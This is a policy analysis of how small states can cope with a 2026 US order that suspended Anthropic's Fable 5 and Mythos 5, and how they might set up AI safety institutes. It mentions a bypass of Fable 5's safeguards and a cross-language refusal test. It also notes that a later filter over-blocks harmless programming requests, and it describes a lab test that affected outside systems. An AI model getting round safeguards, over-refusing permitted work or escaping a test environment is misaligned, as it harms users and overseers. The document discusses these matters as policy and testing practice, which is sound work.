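Anthropic, an American developer, released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its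 own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, while its older models remained available.

Officials had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws. It later tested weaker models already on sale and found that they could identify the same flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

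The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the United States had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Using American software over the internet had not traditionally counted as an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that.

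The United States gave its allies no exemption from the Fable 5 ban. When the British prime minister's office asked for one, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers kept access to an older version, Mythos Preview, but the two that confirmed this, Dragos and Cisco, are both American companies.

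Accounts differ on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already had access when the order was issued. The Next Web lists it among the bodies that the order cut off. But on 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported only that Anthropic was going to give the agency access, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of negotiation over the terms. ENISA had probably been promised access but had not yet received it.

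On 26 June the US government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an extra filter that blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations for longer. ENISA began testing it about three months late, for defensive use only and without access to the newer version, 5.1.

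### What contracts and alliances were worth

Governments and companies that had bought the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the order bound the developer. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey add that customers usually had no contractual remedy. Plans for supplier failure had assumed that the supplier would break down or go bankrupt, but in this case it was obeying the law. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to ask for contract terms on notice and transition where they can get them. One useful term would require the supplier to switch customers automatically to another of its models. This would have kept most services running in June, since Anthropic's older models were unaffected.

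Close cooperation on AI did not protect Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The British government has also committed £2 billion to public computing. A testing partnership such as Singapore's with Microsoft may therefore give a small state knowledge without securing its supply of AI.

The outgoing Biden administration had already given small allies a warning in January 2025, when it issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips and models. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. The middle group included Singapore and even two NATO members, Estonia and Luxembourg. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

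The June episode is easy to overstate. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that customers lost two models and kept the rest of the service, and it rejects the idea that the order was a switch aimed at Europe. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few public services can have depended on it. But the order was not quite an isolated event. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

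### What a dependent state can still control

A small state cannot afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for such work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. They expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A state that paid for one would soon have to pay again to keep up, because costs at the frontier have more than doubled each year.

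They argue that a state without a frontier developer can still control four things. First, it can run models on machines inside the country, which they estimate would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Second, it can adapt an open-weight model to a national language or to a field such as local law, for a few million dollars per model. Third, it can control its data by deciding which records may go to a foreign service and giving officials the power to audit the systems that process them. This costs less and is mostly legal work. Fourth, it can test what it buys and train people to do the testing, for tens of millions of dollars a year.

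These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for dependent states of every size, and a very small country would have to do less. The table illustrates what a country of one million people might spend each year on a modest version of all four, plus foreign models for everyday use. It is not an estimate for any real government.

| Item | What it pays for | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign frontier models | 10,000 officials making 20 requests each working day | $1.6 million |
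| Domestic machines | 128 AI chips, electricity, upkeep and eight engineers | $4.0 million |
| Control of data | Four lawyers and auditors | $0.3 million |
| Local-language model | A new adapted model every three years, at $3 million | $1.0 million |
| Testing | Six testers and their computing time | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $7.9 million |

The first line uses the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sends and $40 per million that the model writes. If requests average 2,000 tokens and answers 500, 44 million requests a year cost about $0.7 million to send and $0.9 million to answer. Long automated tasks use far more tokens, so this cost could grow quickly.

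The cost in the second line of the table depends on the size of the model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 chips to run it. The illustration assumes a purchase of two sets of 64, so that one can serve as a backup if the other fails. The price of the large cluster implies $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, but a small buyer would probably pay more, so the table assumes $60,000 per chip, with replacement after four years. Electricity adds about $0.4 million a year at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, engineers add $0.8 million, and maintenance, storage and space add $0.9 million.

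The total is about $8 per resident, which is 0.02 per cent of national income where income is $40,000 a head and about 0.13 per cent where it is $6,000. In the richer country, finding the eighteen specialists would be harder than finding the money. The six-person testing team is much smaller than the one Woodward and Rogoyski have in mind. It could check whether a benefits assistant gives correct answers in the local language, but it could not examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

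The domestic machines take up half the budget, so a poorer country might leave them out at first. It could still keep its most sensitive records away from foreign services by handling them without AI or with a smaller open-weight model that runs on a few chips.

### What governments have built so far

Governments often call projects of this kind "sovereign AI". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, launched an index of them in April 2026 and updated it in August. The index includes only projects with material public investment in computing, models or data that governments tie to national strategic interests. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 184 such projects, of which about 59 per cent involve infrastructure, 32 per cent models and 9 per cent data.

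The projects span 67 countries, but 40 per cent of those countries have only one, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Papua New Guinea started the first project in the Pacific and the Dominican Republic the first in the Caribbean, but neither is a small state by the World Bank's measure.

Spending is much more concentrated. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Most other countries have disclosed no more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals are uncertain because they combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, which CNAS's sources do not consistently separate.

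More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all projects openly rely on an American company. Nvidia, an American firm, supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the two editions, but a project can use imported chips without naming a partner. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence from American cloud services to American hardware. This can still be worthwhile, because a supplier can stop a cloud service in an evening but can't take back delivered chips so easily.

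Most governments that build on an existing model also start from an American one. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their base, 14 use Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries, including Singapore, which uses Alibaba's Qwen.

In about 40 per cent of the model projects, governments train models from scratch, and CNAS finds all of these models far behind the frontier. They can still be good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's own model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Small states could learn from Ticino, which had a narrow task and a way to measure success before it chose the model.

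### Ways to reduce dependence

#### Negotiated access

A government can ask a producer state to promise continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access stops. Negotiating this costs little money, but the producer state may want something in return. The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for access to chips and a large data-centre project.

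In April 2026 the US Commerce Department opened applications for a programme that helps American companies sell packages of chips, software and models abroad, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). A small state buying such a package could approach the department and ask for a continuity clause.

The promise leaves small states just as dependent, and it is only as reliable as the government that made it. Britain's experience suggests that a state with far less influence would not get an exemption in a crisis. Similarly, the United States could for decades deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite the alliance. Small states can't afford to build an equivalent system for AI, but those in the EU may benefit from a common effort. Techzine reports that the European Commission and ENISA are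 preparing a plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

#### Several suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different producer governments, with an open-weight model as a fallback. The government pays for each request only once, so the extra cost is mostly the work of keeping its software compatible with each supplier. In the illustrative country, two engineers could probably do this for about $0.2 million a year.

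Having two American suppliers protects a ministry if one of them fails or raises its prices, but it offers less protection against the US government, which restricted models from two companies in the same month. Adding a Chinese supplier would spread that risk, and both CEPA and the Stimson Center, in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, expect the withdrawal to push customers towards Chinese models. However, a small state that buys from one country may anger the other, as the conditions on the UAE suggest, and China can restrict exports too. For most ministries, a second American or European supplier is a reasonable first step because it is cheap, though it leaves the political risk largely in place.

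#### Open-weight models

CEPA says open models appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban their use, but this holds only for a copy that a government runs itself. A ministry that uses the same model through a foreign cloud service can lose access to it, as Anthropic's customers did with Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights in their own country and own enough chips to run them, which is the $4 million line in the illustration.

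The government would still need to import chips and new model versions, and access to new versions could become political. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, 179 technology founders and companies wrote to the US government to defend access to them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement in favour of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite position to officials. A restriction would apply first to American users, but it might also affect a small state that buys cloud services from American companies.

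The main objection to open-weight models is their quality. A joint British and American assessment in July found Kimi K3 ahead of earlier open-weight models on security tasks but well behind the best closed ones. That gap matters much more to an agency that defends a national network than to an office that sorts letters or summarises planning applications. Staff also need to check a weaker model's work more, which adds a cost that isn't included in the model's price.

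#### Shared regional computing

If four countries of one million people shared the domestic machines in the illustration, each would pay about $1 million a year and need to find two engineers instead of eight. A project of about this size has begun at the University of Cape Town, which has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared computing. It plans to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by the project's third year, which works out to about $14,000 of equipment per user. British and Canadian public funds support the wider programme. In Europe, Estonia and Iceland are among the countries that share LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland.

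Each member would then depend on the host's electricity, network and goodwill as well as on imported chips. The harder problem is deciding who gets priority. Researchers can wait a week to use a shared machine, but a hospital service can't, and if foreign services were withdrawn, every member would need the machines on the same day. The members would have to agree in advance on a minimum share for each country's essential services. They should also test the agreement together under heavy load, since it may otherwise fail when they need it.

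#### Hosting data centres

A state can invite foreign companies to build data centres on its territory, as Kenya is doing with geothermal power and Bhutan hopes to do. The investor normally pays for the buildings and machines, while the host provides land and electricity, often with tax concessions. The public therefore bears a cost that is hard to see in a budget.

Hosting a data centre would not by itself have preserved access in June. The order covered foreign nationals wherever the computers were located, so Anthropic's software running in a Nairobi data centre would have become unavailable too. The investor also owns the machines, and the chips may be subject to American export conditions.

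For the smallest states, the main objection to hosting a large cluster is electricity. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, more than Fiji's whole grid produces on average. A country with power to spare could make hosting more useful by asking for part of the capacity. Just 128 of the 100,000 chips would be enough to supply the domestic machines in the illustration. The government would need to secure a contractual right to run models of its choice on them before construction began, when it would have more leverage over the investor.

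### Buying now or insuring against withdrawal

Some analysts think small states should concentrate on buying and using AI. The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, expects countries to fall behind mainly because they fail to use what is available. Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues (2026), writing for Brookings, warn that sovereign AI can lead to duplicated or stranded public investment, and suggest managing dependence instead. Many sovereign projects also lack clear funding and technical expertise, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. A small government that assigns its few engineers to a data centre may have nobody left to improve public services.

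The first two of these warnings date from January and February 2026, before the withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski, who wrote after the withdrawal, treat access that another state can revoke as a security risk and want governments to add it to their national risk registers. They agree that a country needs to use AI well, and they don't propose that small states build frontier models. They disagree with the first group about how much to spend on a fallback.

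How a small state should secure access depends partly on how often that access will be withdrawn. The June 2026 controls are a single case, as Woodward and Rogoyski admit. They argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, and note that an executive order that month set up a process for reviewing frontier models before release. On the other hand, American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and the US government lifted the June controls within three weeks.

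The rest of the calculation depends on how much a country loses while the model is unavailable. In the illustration, the domestic machines cost $4 million a year. If a serious withdrawal happens once every five years, they must prevent $20 million of harm each time to pay for themselves as insurance. Over an interruption as long as Fable 5's, that is roughly $1 million a day, or $1 per resident per day. A country that uses AI to draft letters and summarise reports would lose far less, but one that uses it to process customs declarations, answer emergency calls and defend its networks could easily lose more. Domestic machines are also useful between crises if they process records that the government won't send abroad, so their value as insurance need not justify the whole cost.

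Almost no small state knows its own figure. A ministry can get a first estimate by warning staff, then turning off its main AI supplier for a day and recording which services stop, which continue on the second supplier, and how many mistakes the fallback makes. If almost nothing stops, the ministry can spend the $4 million on better services and repeat the test the next year.

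## Deciding whether to set up an AI safety institute

The six testers in the illustrative budget for a country of one million people could check the government's own AI services but not frontier models. A government that hires such people must decide where they will work, what else they will do and whether to call them an AI safety institute. Using that name would commit the government to very little, because even an office that only wrote guidance would qualify. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the ten countries and the EU that agreed in Seoul in 2024 to support such institutes described the work as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance".

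### What the work requires

An institute's possible functions differ greatly in the staff and access they need.

| Function | What it needs | What a team of five to ten could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models before release | Developers' cooperation, secure facilities, specialists in each danger | Very little alone |
| Testing released models | Paid access or downloaded weights | Run published tests and write new ones for local languages and services |
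| Research | Depends on the topic | One narrow subject, with a university |
| Advice to ministers | People who can judge published results | Nearly all of it |
| Standards | Time on technical committees | Join one or two committees |
| Incident response | Staff on call day and night | Collect and analyse reports, but not handle emergencies |
| A seat abroad | An invitation | Send one well-prepared expert |

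To find out whether a new model can help with a cyberattack, specialists build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model tools and record how far it gets. They try many ways of instructing it, because a model that fails with poor instructions may succeed with better ones. *A troubling rogue AI incident* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute is one of very few organisations with several such networks. Tests for biological misuse need biologists. Much of the work has to be repeated for every important release. The developer also has to supply the model early, preferably without its usual safeguards. If the model refuses a request because of those safeguards, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got round them.

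Released models are much easier to test. Britain's institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes already use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The computing is also affordable. Running a model ten times on each of 500 tasks, with a million tokens of input and 50,000 of output per run, would cost about $50,000 at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2. A small team is most useful when it writes tests that nobody else will. For example, Icelandic testers could translate a few hundred dangerous requests into Icelandic and count how often a model answers the translations after refusing the English versions.

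Advising ministers takes good judgement but few people. When a developer publishes two hundred pages of test results with a new model, two well-read officials can tell the minister within a day or two whether anything in the results affects the country's hospitals or banks.

Keeping one person on duty at all times for incident response takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. That would be most of a small institute's staff, and a national cybersecurity agency may already have such a rota. The institute can still collect reports of what went wrong. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann described work on a common framework for reporting AI incidents. A small team could use that framework instead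 of designing its own.

A team of eight might have a head, three testers, two advisers, a researcher, and one person to handle standards and international meetings. At the cost per person assumed for the six testers, the team would cost about $1.3 million a year.

### How Britain and Germany designed theirs

Britain started its institute with £100 million, when the American one had $10 million for a year, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Within 81 days the British institute had hired people with more than fifty years' combined experience at frontier developers. In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science ministry that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

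Germany started on a much smaller scale. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute (DE-AISI), which began as a "virtual" body with no permanent legal form. Its core consists of existing staff at the federal cybersecurity office (BSI), which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which covers safety. A ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that this core was operating, and the government plans to expand it in a second phase. A small state hardly needs a new organisation at the start if a country of 83 million people can begin without one.

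#### Mandate

Germans disagree about how much DE-AISI should cover. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would include privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Neither mandate suits a team of eight, because Bitkom's mostly requires early access to models and many specialists, and the researchers' would leave about one person for each subject. A small state would do better with a different narrow mandate, such as testing the AI systems that its own public bodies buy.

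There is more agreement that DE-AISI should not regulate. Interest groups argued that developers would cooperate more readily with a body that could not penalise them, and BSI has confirmed that the institute will not do market surveillance. Both host agencies are regulators, however, which makes the starting arrangement a little awkward. The EU's AI Office has the same double role. More than a hundred days after its launch in 2024, it still had no head for its safety unit, although the Centre for Future Generations does not show that the double role caused the delay.

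#### Legal form and pay

Pralle and colleagues suggest making DE-AISI a limited company owned by the federal government, partly to give it more freedom over pay and spending. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, already has this form, but parliament had to pass a special law in 2023 to loosen the pay and budget rules that still applied to it. A small state that creates a company to avoid civil-service pay rules should check whether the finance ministry's rules would still apply to it.

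Britain kept its institute inside government and paid specialists an allowance on top of the ordinary civil-service salary. In 2025 its job advertisements offered technical staff up to £145,000, about half of it from the allowance. This is still less than the private sector pays. An allowance is quicker to arrange than a new legal form for the institute, and a government can withdraw it when the shortage of specialists ends. But in a small ministry everybody will know who receives it, so the government should tie it to specific skills and let officials elsewhere in government qualify.

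#### Access to models

Developers share their models with the British institute voluntarily, and other governments can interfere. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, but a small state would have been less likely to regain it.

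Voluntary access may also affect what testers are willing to publish. Wählisch warns that an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully could lose access to the next model. Meanwhile, the developer can cite government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded. A small institute should insist on a right to publish, even if it loses some access as a result.

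Good work seems to help an institute gain access. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because its work was the best, not because it was the first. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests a small institute could gain access by becoming very good at one kind of test.

#### Who must act on a finding

The British institute can't make a company act on its findings. Wählisch therefore wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, when its own institute must involve BSI, BNetzA or the EU's AI Office, and when the institute should tell the public.

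A small government could set out on a single page most of what should happen when its institute finds a fault. If the fault is in a hospital system, a named official in the health ministry would have to reply in writing within ten days and could suspend the system. If it is in a foreign model, the institute would tell the developer and a larger partner institute on the same day, and warn the ministries that use the model. Without such a page, a good report may go unanswered.

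#### Safeguards and independence

In July 2026 a test at the British institute affected computer systems outside the institute. Testing therefore needs its own safeguards, and Wählisch recommends strict control of outside connections, continuous monitoring and independent review of serious incidents. A small institute may not have anyone free to watch a test overnight, so it should run such tests on isolated machines or leave them to others.

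A new government can also redirect an institute, as the Trump administration did with the American one. Stable funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome results help protect against this. Both matter especially in small states, where the minister may know the whole team personally and find it easier to pressure them.

### The forms open to a small state

#### A separate institute

A separate institute is the most visible option and the easiest to protect from a ministry's other priorities. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts the budget of Australia's institute at A$29.4 million over four years and Singapore's at around A$11 million a year, compared with about A$460 million for Britain's in the 2025 spending review. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute.

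Even the budget of Australia's institute, about A$7.4 million a year, would be a heavy expense for a very small country. It works out at 27 cents per Australian, but would be almost A$15 per person in a country of 500,000. A separate organisation also needs its own accounts, personnel and security staff, who could easily take up two or three posts in an institute of eight.

#### A unit in a ministry or cybersecurity agency

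A unit inside an existing body avoids most of those overheads. A cybersecurity agency usually has staff with security clearance, secure machines and an emergency rota. However, it may treat every AI problem as a hacking problem and neglect a benefits assistant that gives wrong answers. A unit in a digital ministry would be closer to public services, but that ministry often also promotes AI. Either unit needs its own budget line, or its parent body will borrow its staff whenever something else becomes urgent.

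A unit inside an existing organisation can start quickly. The Centre for Future Generations noted that Singapore had adapted an existing centre and tested a frontier model early, though it also observed that institutes built from scratch, like Britain's, appeared to move faster.

#### A university centre

A government can designate a university centre as its AI safety institute, as Singapore did. Such a centre can often pay more flexibly than a ministry, publish freely and train students who later work elsewhere in government. France instead combined a national computer-science institute with a measurement laboratory.

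Universities reward staff for publishing papers, and answering a minister's question about a hospital contract rarely produces one. A government that relies on a university centre therefore needs a contract that reserves staff time for its requests. The centre also depends on the university's finances. *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2025) describes New Zealand's universities as more underfunded than ever and cutting courses and staff. A centre at such a university could lose its specialists to cuts unrelated to AI.

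#### A shared regional body

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network under Malaysia's chairmanship in 2025. Its members include Brunei and Timor-Leste, each with fewer than 1.5 million people. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, describes two parallel efforts, one to build capacity in each country and one to coordinate the region.

According to Digital Watch, Deo also warned in New Delhi in February 2026 that standards have no effect without an agency that can enforce them, and he called for lasting institutions, technical capacity and money. A network can let Brunei use tests written in Singapore, but it doesn't give Brunei anyone to run them on a system its health ministry is about to buy. A regional body can share test sets, training and an expert on international committees, but each member still needs at least one official who can apply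 the results at home.

Governments that work together regionally also need to agree on whose requests come first. If ten governments share five testers and each wants its own system tested before the budget year ends, half will have to wait, and the largest contributor will probably have its system tested on time.

#### Buying tests from others

A government can hire an outside company or nonprofit for each test. A three-person team working for six weeks at $1,500 a day each would cost $135,000, so the eight-person unit costs about as much per year as ten such tests. For a country that buys two or three important AI systems annually, hiring outside teams is much cheaper, although they won't be there to advise ministers between contracts.

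The buyer has to know what to ask for. If an official requests "a safety test" of an AI tax assistant, the contractor may deliver a general report on rude language when the ministry needed to know how often the assistant gives the wrong deadline. The evaluator may also work for the developer whose model it is testing, so the contract should require it to disclose this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's institute help set requirements for testing firms and that the national accreditation service certify those that meet them. Foreign governments could then hire the certified firms too, which could make it easier for them to choose a good evaluator.

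### The case for a small institute

An institute gives a government assessments that are independent of suppliers. When American officials and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5 in June 2026, most other governments could only wait to see who was right. A small team might not have settled that question, since it would have needed the details of the method. It could more realistically test suppliers' claims to its own government, such as that a chatbot is 95 per cent accurate in the national language.

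Language is a good reason to test AI models locally. A British tester is unlikely to notice that a model confuses two Dhivehi words for a medical condition, and a developer will earn little by fixing the fault. The Maldives therefore gets more from ten hours of its own testing in Dhivehi than from repeating ten hours of British tests in English. This work needs fluent speakers who know the subject, but a health ministry can supply them whether or not the country has an institute.

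Greg Sadler, who heads the Australian charity Good Ancestors Policy, argued for an AI safety institute before Australia founded one. In The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, he wrote that if a country depends on others for technical expertise, they may use that dependence against it in negotiations. He also thought an institute carried less political risk than an AI law, because American technology companies had complained to their government about Australian plans to regulate. An institute that only tests and advises gives foreign companies little to complain about, which matters more for small states because they can't easily absorb a trade dispute.

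Influence is a weaker argument for setting up an institute. Sadler expected one to give Australia a say in international discussions, but Australia belonged to the International Network before it had an institute, and a small state could found one and still not be invited. In New Delhi, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made the more modest claim that small states can't dictate rules for AI that comes from elsewhere but can turn scientific knowledge into workable policy. She compared this to aviation, where authorities set safe distances between aircraft only after long research and simulation.

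### The case against

A small state's institute risks repeating work that larger institutes already do. At least ten countries have followed Britain in setting up institutes, and there are only a few frontier models to test. If Fiji runs a published cybersecurity test on the same English-language model as Britain and gets the same score, it has learned almost nothing. Fiji can avoid this by requiring its team, before each test, to check whether anyone has published the result and to write down what would be different locally.

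Scarce talent is a harder problem. The people who could test AI systems often already maintain the tax office's software or teach the country's only machine-learning course. Supporters of an institute reply that interesting work can attract specialists from abroad. Britain did bring technical talent into government despite lower pay, but it could offer early access to the newest models and more than a hundred technical colleagues. The Solomon Islands government can't offer either, so it may do better to second existing officials for two days a week.

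A small state's institute also has little leverage over developers. If Britain can't compel a developer to delay a release, Malta's institute won't be able to either. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, as Weatherall points out, or roughly a thousand times the Australian institute's four-year budget. An institute can still influence its own government. A ministry can refuse a contract, demand a correction before paying or keep a person in charge of each decision. These measures don't reduce the danger from a model that criminals use abroad, so a government that mainly wants protection from frontier risks will get little of it from a small institute.

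These arguments favour having the capacity to test and advise, but they give much weaker support for a separate organisation. Local testing needs skilled people and a minister who will act on their results. A separate institute would make the country more visible abroad, but its overheads would strain domestic resources.

### New Zealand's debate

New Zealand has no AI safety institute. In 2025 Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, and Chris McGavin, his partner in a consultancy, wrote an open letter to the leaders of the two main parties, calling for risk-based regulation and "a national AI oversight body". More than 500 people had signed by that November, according to The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?*

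Alistair Knott, a professor of AI at the same university, supported the letter in the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*. He argued that safety institutes were becoming a key channel for international talks and that New Zealand was missing some of those talks because it had no institute. A national body could also coordinate domestic laws on how people use AI. He saw no need for New Zealand to have its own AI Act to govern how multinational companies develop their models.

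Knott's work complicates the first argument. He co-leads a project on social media governance for the Global Partnership on AI, which he says had a significant impact on two EU laws. New Zealand had no AI safety institute at the time. A country can therefore have influence through individual experts, though that influence depends on a few people finding the time.

Calls for an AI safety institute grew in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies asked governments to help slow development. Lensen said an institute like Australia's would leave New Zealand better prepared for both present harms and possible existential ones (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*). He wanted it to "oversee and govern" the use of AI, which is closer to a regulator's job than a safety institute's. Researchers in computing and law also called for an AI office or institute (Mitchell, 2026,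 *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*).

People in this debate often want different things: a testing institute, an office to coordinate ministries, or a regulator. Australia has created the first two separately. HSF Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that the country's safety institute, announced in November 2025, works alongside existing regulators. The newer Office of AI sits in the prime minister's department. New Zealand's Labour Party proposed a coordinating office, not a testing institute.

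The government relies on existing law and has seen no need for any of these bodies. MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand* says that firms may delay using AI if they are unsure how the law will change. When Labour announced its plan, David Seymour, the minister for regulation, replied that AI was already regulated. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that he pointed to his ministry's guidance for government departments and to Netsafe, an online safety organisation. Both are useful, but neither provides anyone to test AI models.

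New Zealand has still supported international statements on AI safety. It signed a broad ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In October 2024 it also joined the earlier Bletchley Declaration, as Judith Collins, then the responsible minister, announced in the government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. It did not sign the separate Seoul statement on institutes, so it has not broken a promise by going without one.

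In July 2026 Knott suggested a cheaper option in the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia’s ‘Office of AI’?*. The government is already bringing its digital services together in an agency within the Public Service Commission, and MBIE is setting up an Institute for Advanced Technology that will include a national centre of AI expertise. Knott thinks these two bodies provide much of the structure and expertise that an AI office would need. He belongs to a group applying for funding from MBIE's AI programme, and Lensen's consultancy works on AI, so both men might gain from a larger government role. Their proposals still deserve consideration.

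The November election left Labour's office without a clear route into government, because the parties of the left could not form a majority even with the Opportunity Party's support (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). If the coalition stays in power, Knott's route is more likely, because ministers could present it as making better use of bodies they have already approved. A unit of six to eight people in the new digital agency could test what departments buy, and the technology institute could do the research. The unit could also ask to share tests with its Australian counterpart, since the two countries use many of the same suppliers.

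### When each form makes sense

A separate institute makes sense for a rich state that can fill about twenty posts without taking key people from its regulators and can guarantee funding for at least five years. The institute should also have a speciality that larger institutes want, such as testing models in several Asian languages. Singapore meets these conditions. Luxembourg could probably meet them too, because it recruits from three neighbouring countries, but few other countries with under 1.5 million people could.

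A unit in the cybersecurity agency suits a country where that agency already works well and the greatest worry is attacks on banks, power or government networks. If the government mainly wants to know whether its public services are reliable, the digital ministry is a better place for the unit. The unit should then report its findings to the auditor general as well as to the minister, so that the people promoting a system can't quietly ignore a bad result. Iceland and Estonia could run either kind of unit.

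A university centre is the natural choice when the few suitable specialists already teach and don't want to become officials. The government should be able to pay for at least three permanent posts, and the contract should require the centre to answer urgent questions within days. If the centre depends on one professor, hiring that professor as an adviser would be more honest and cheaper.

A shared body works best for neighbours with similar languages, laws and suppliers. The eastern Caribbean and parts of the Pacific come closest to this description, and both have experience sharing regulators or regulatory schemes. The members need a signed agreement on costs and priorities before they hire anyone, and a named official in each country to receive the results.

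Buying tests is right for a state that makes only a few important AI purchases a year, as most of the poorest and smallest states do. The state needs one official who can write down what the system must do and understand the evaluator's report. Tuvalu or Sierra Leone could start with one test of the next system it buys that affects people's health or income, and pay for the test from that system's budget.

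A government that is unsure whether it needs an institute can begin as Germany did, with a team of existing staff and no permanent legal form. After two years it can count the purchases, rules and services that changed because of the team's findings. If none did, a larger institute is unlikely to help until ministers start using the advice they already get.

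## What AI safety institutes in smaller jurisdictions have done

Singapore has had an AI safety institute since 2024, long enough to ask what its work has changed. Most of the evidence about small states comes from Singapore because no other country usually described as small has its own seat in the International Network. Kenya, Australia, Canada and South Korea have much larger populations, but they are useful comparisons because they also mostly test models built by foreign companies.

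### A university centre and a regulator

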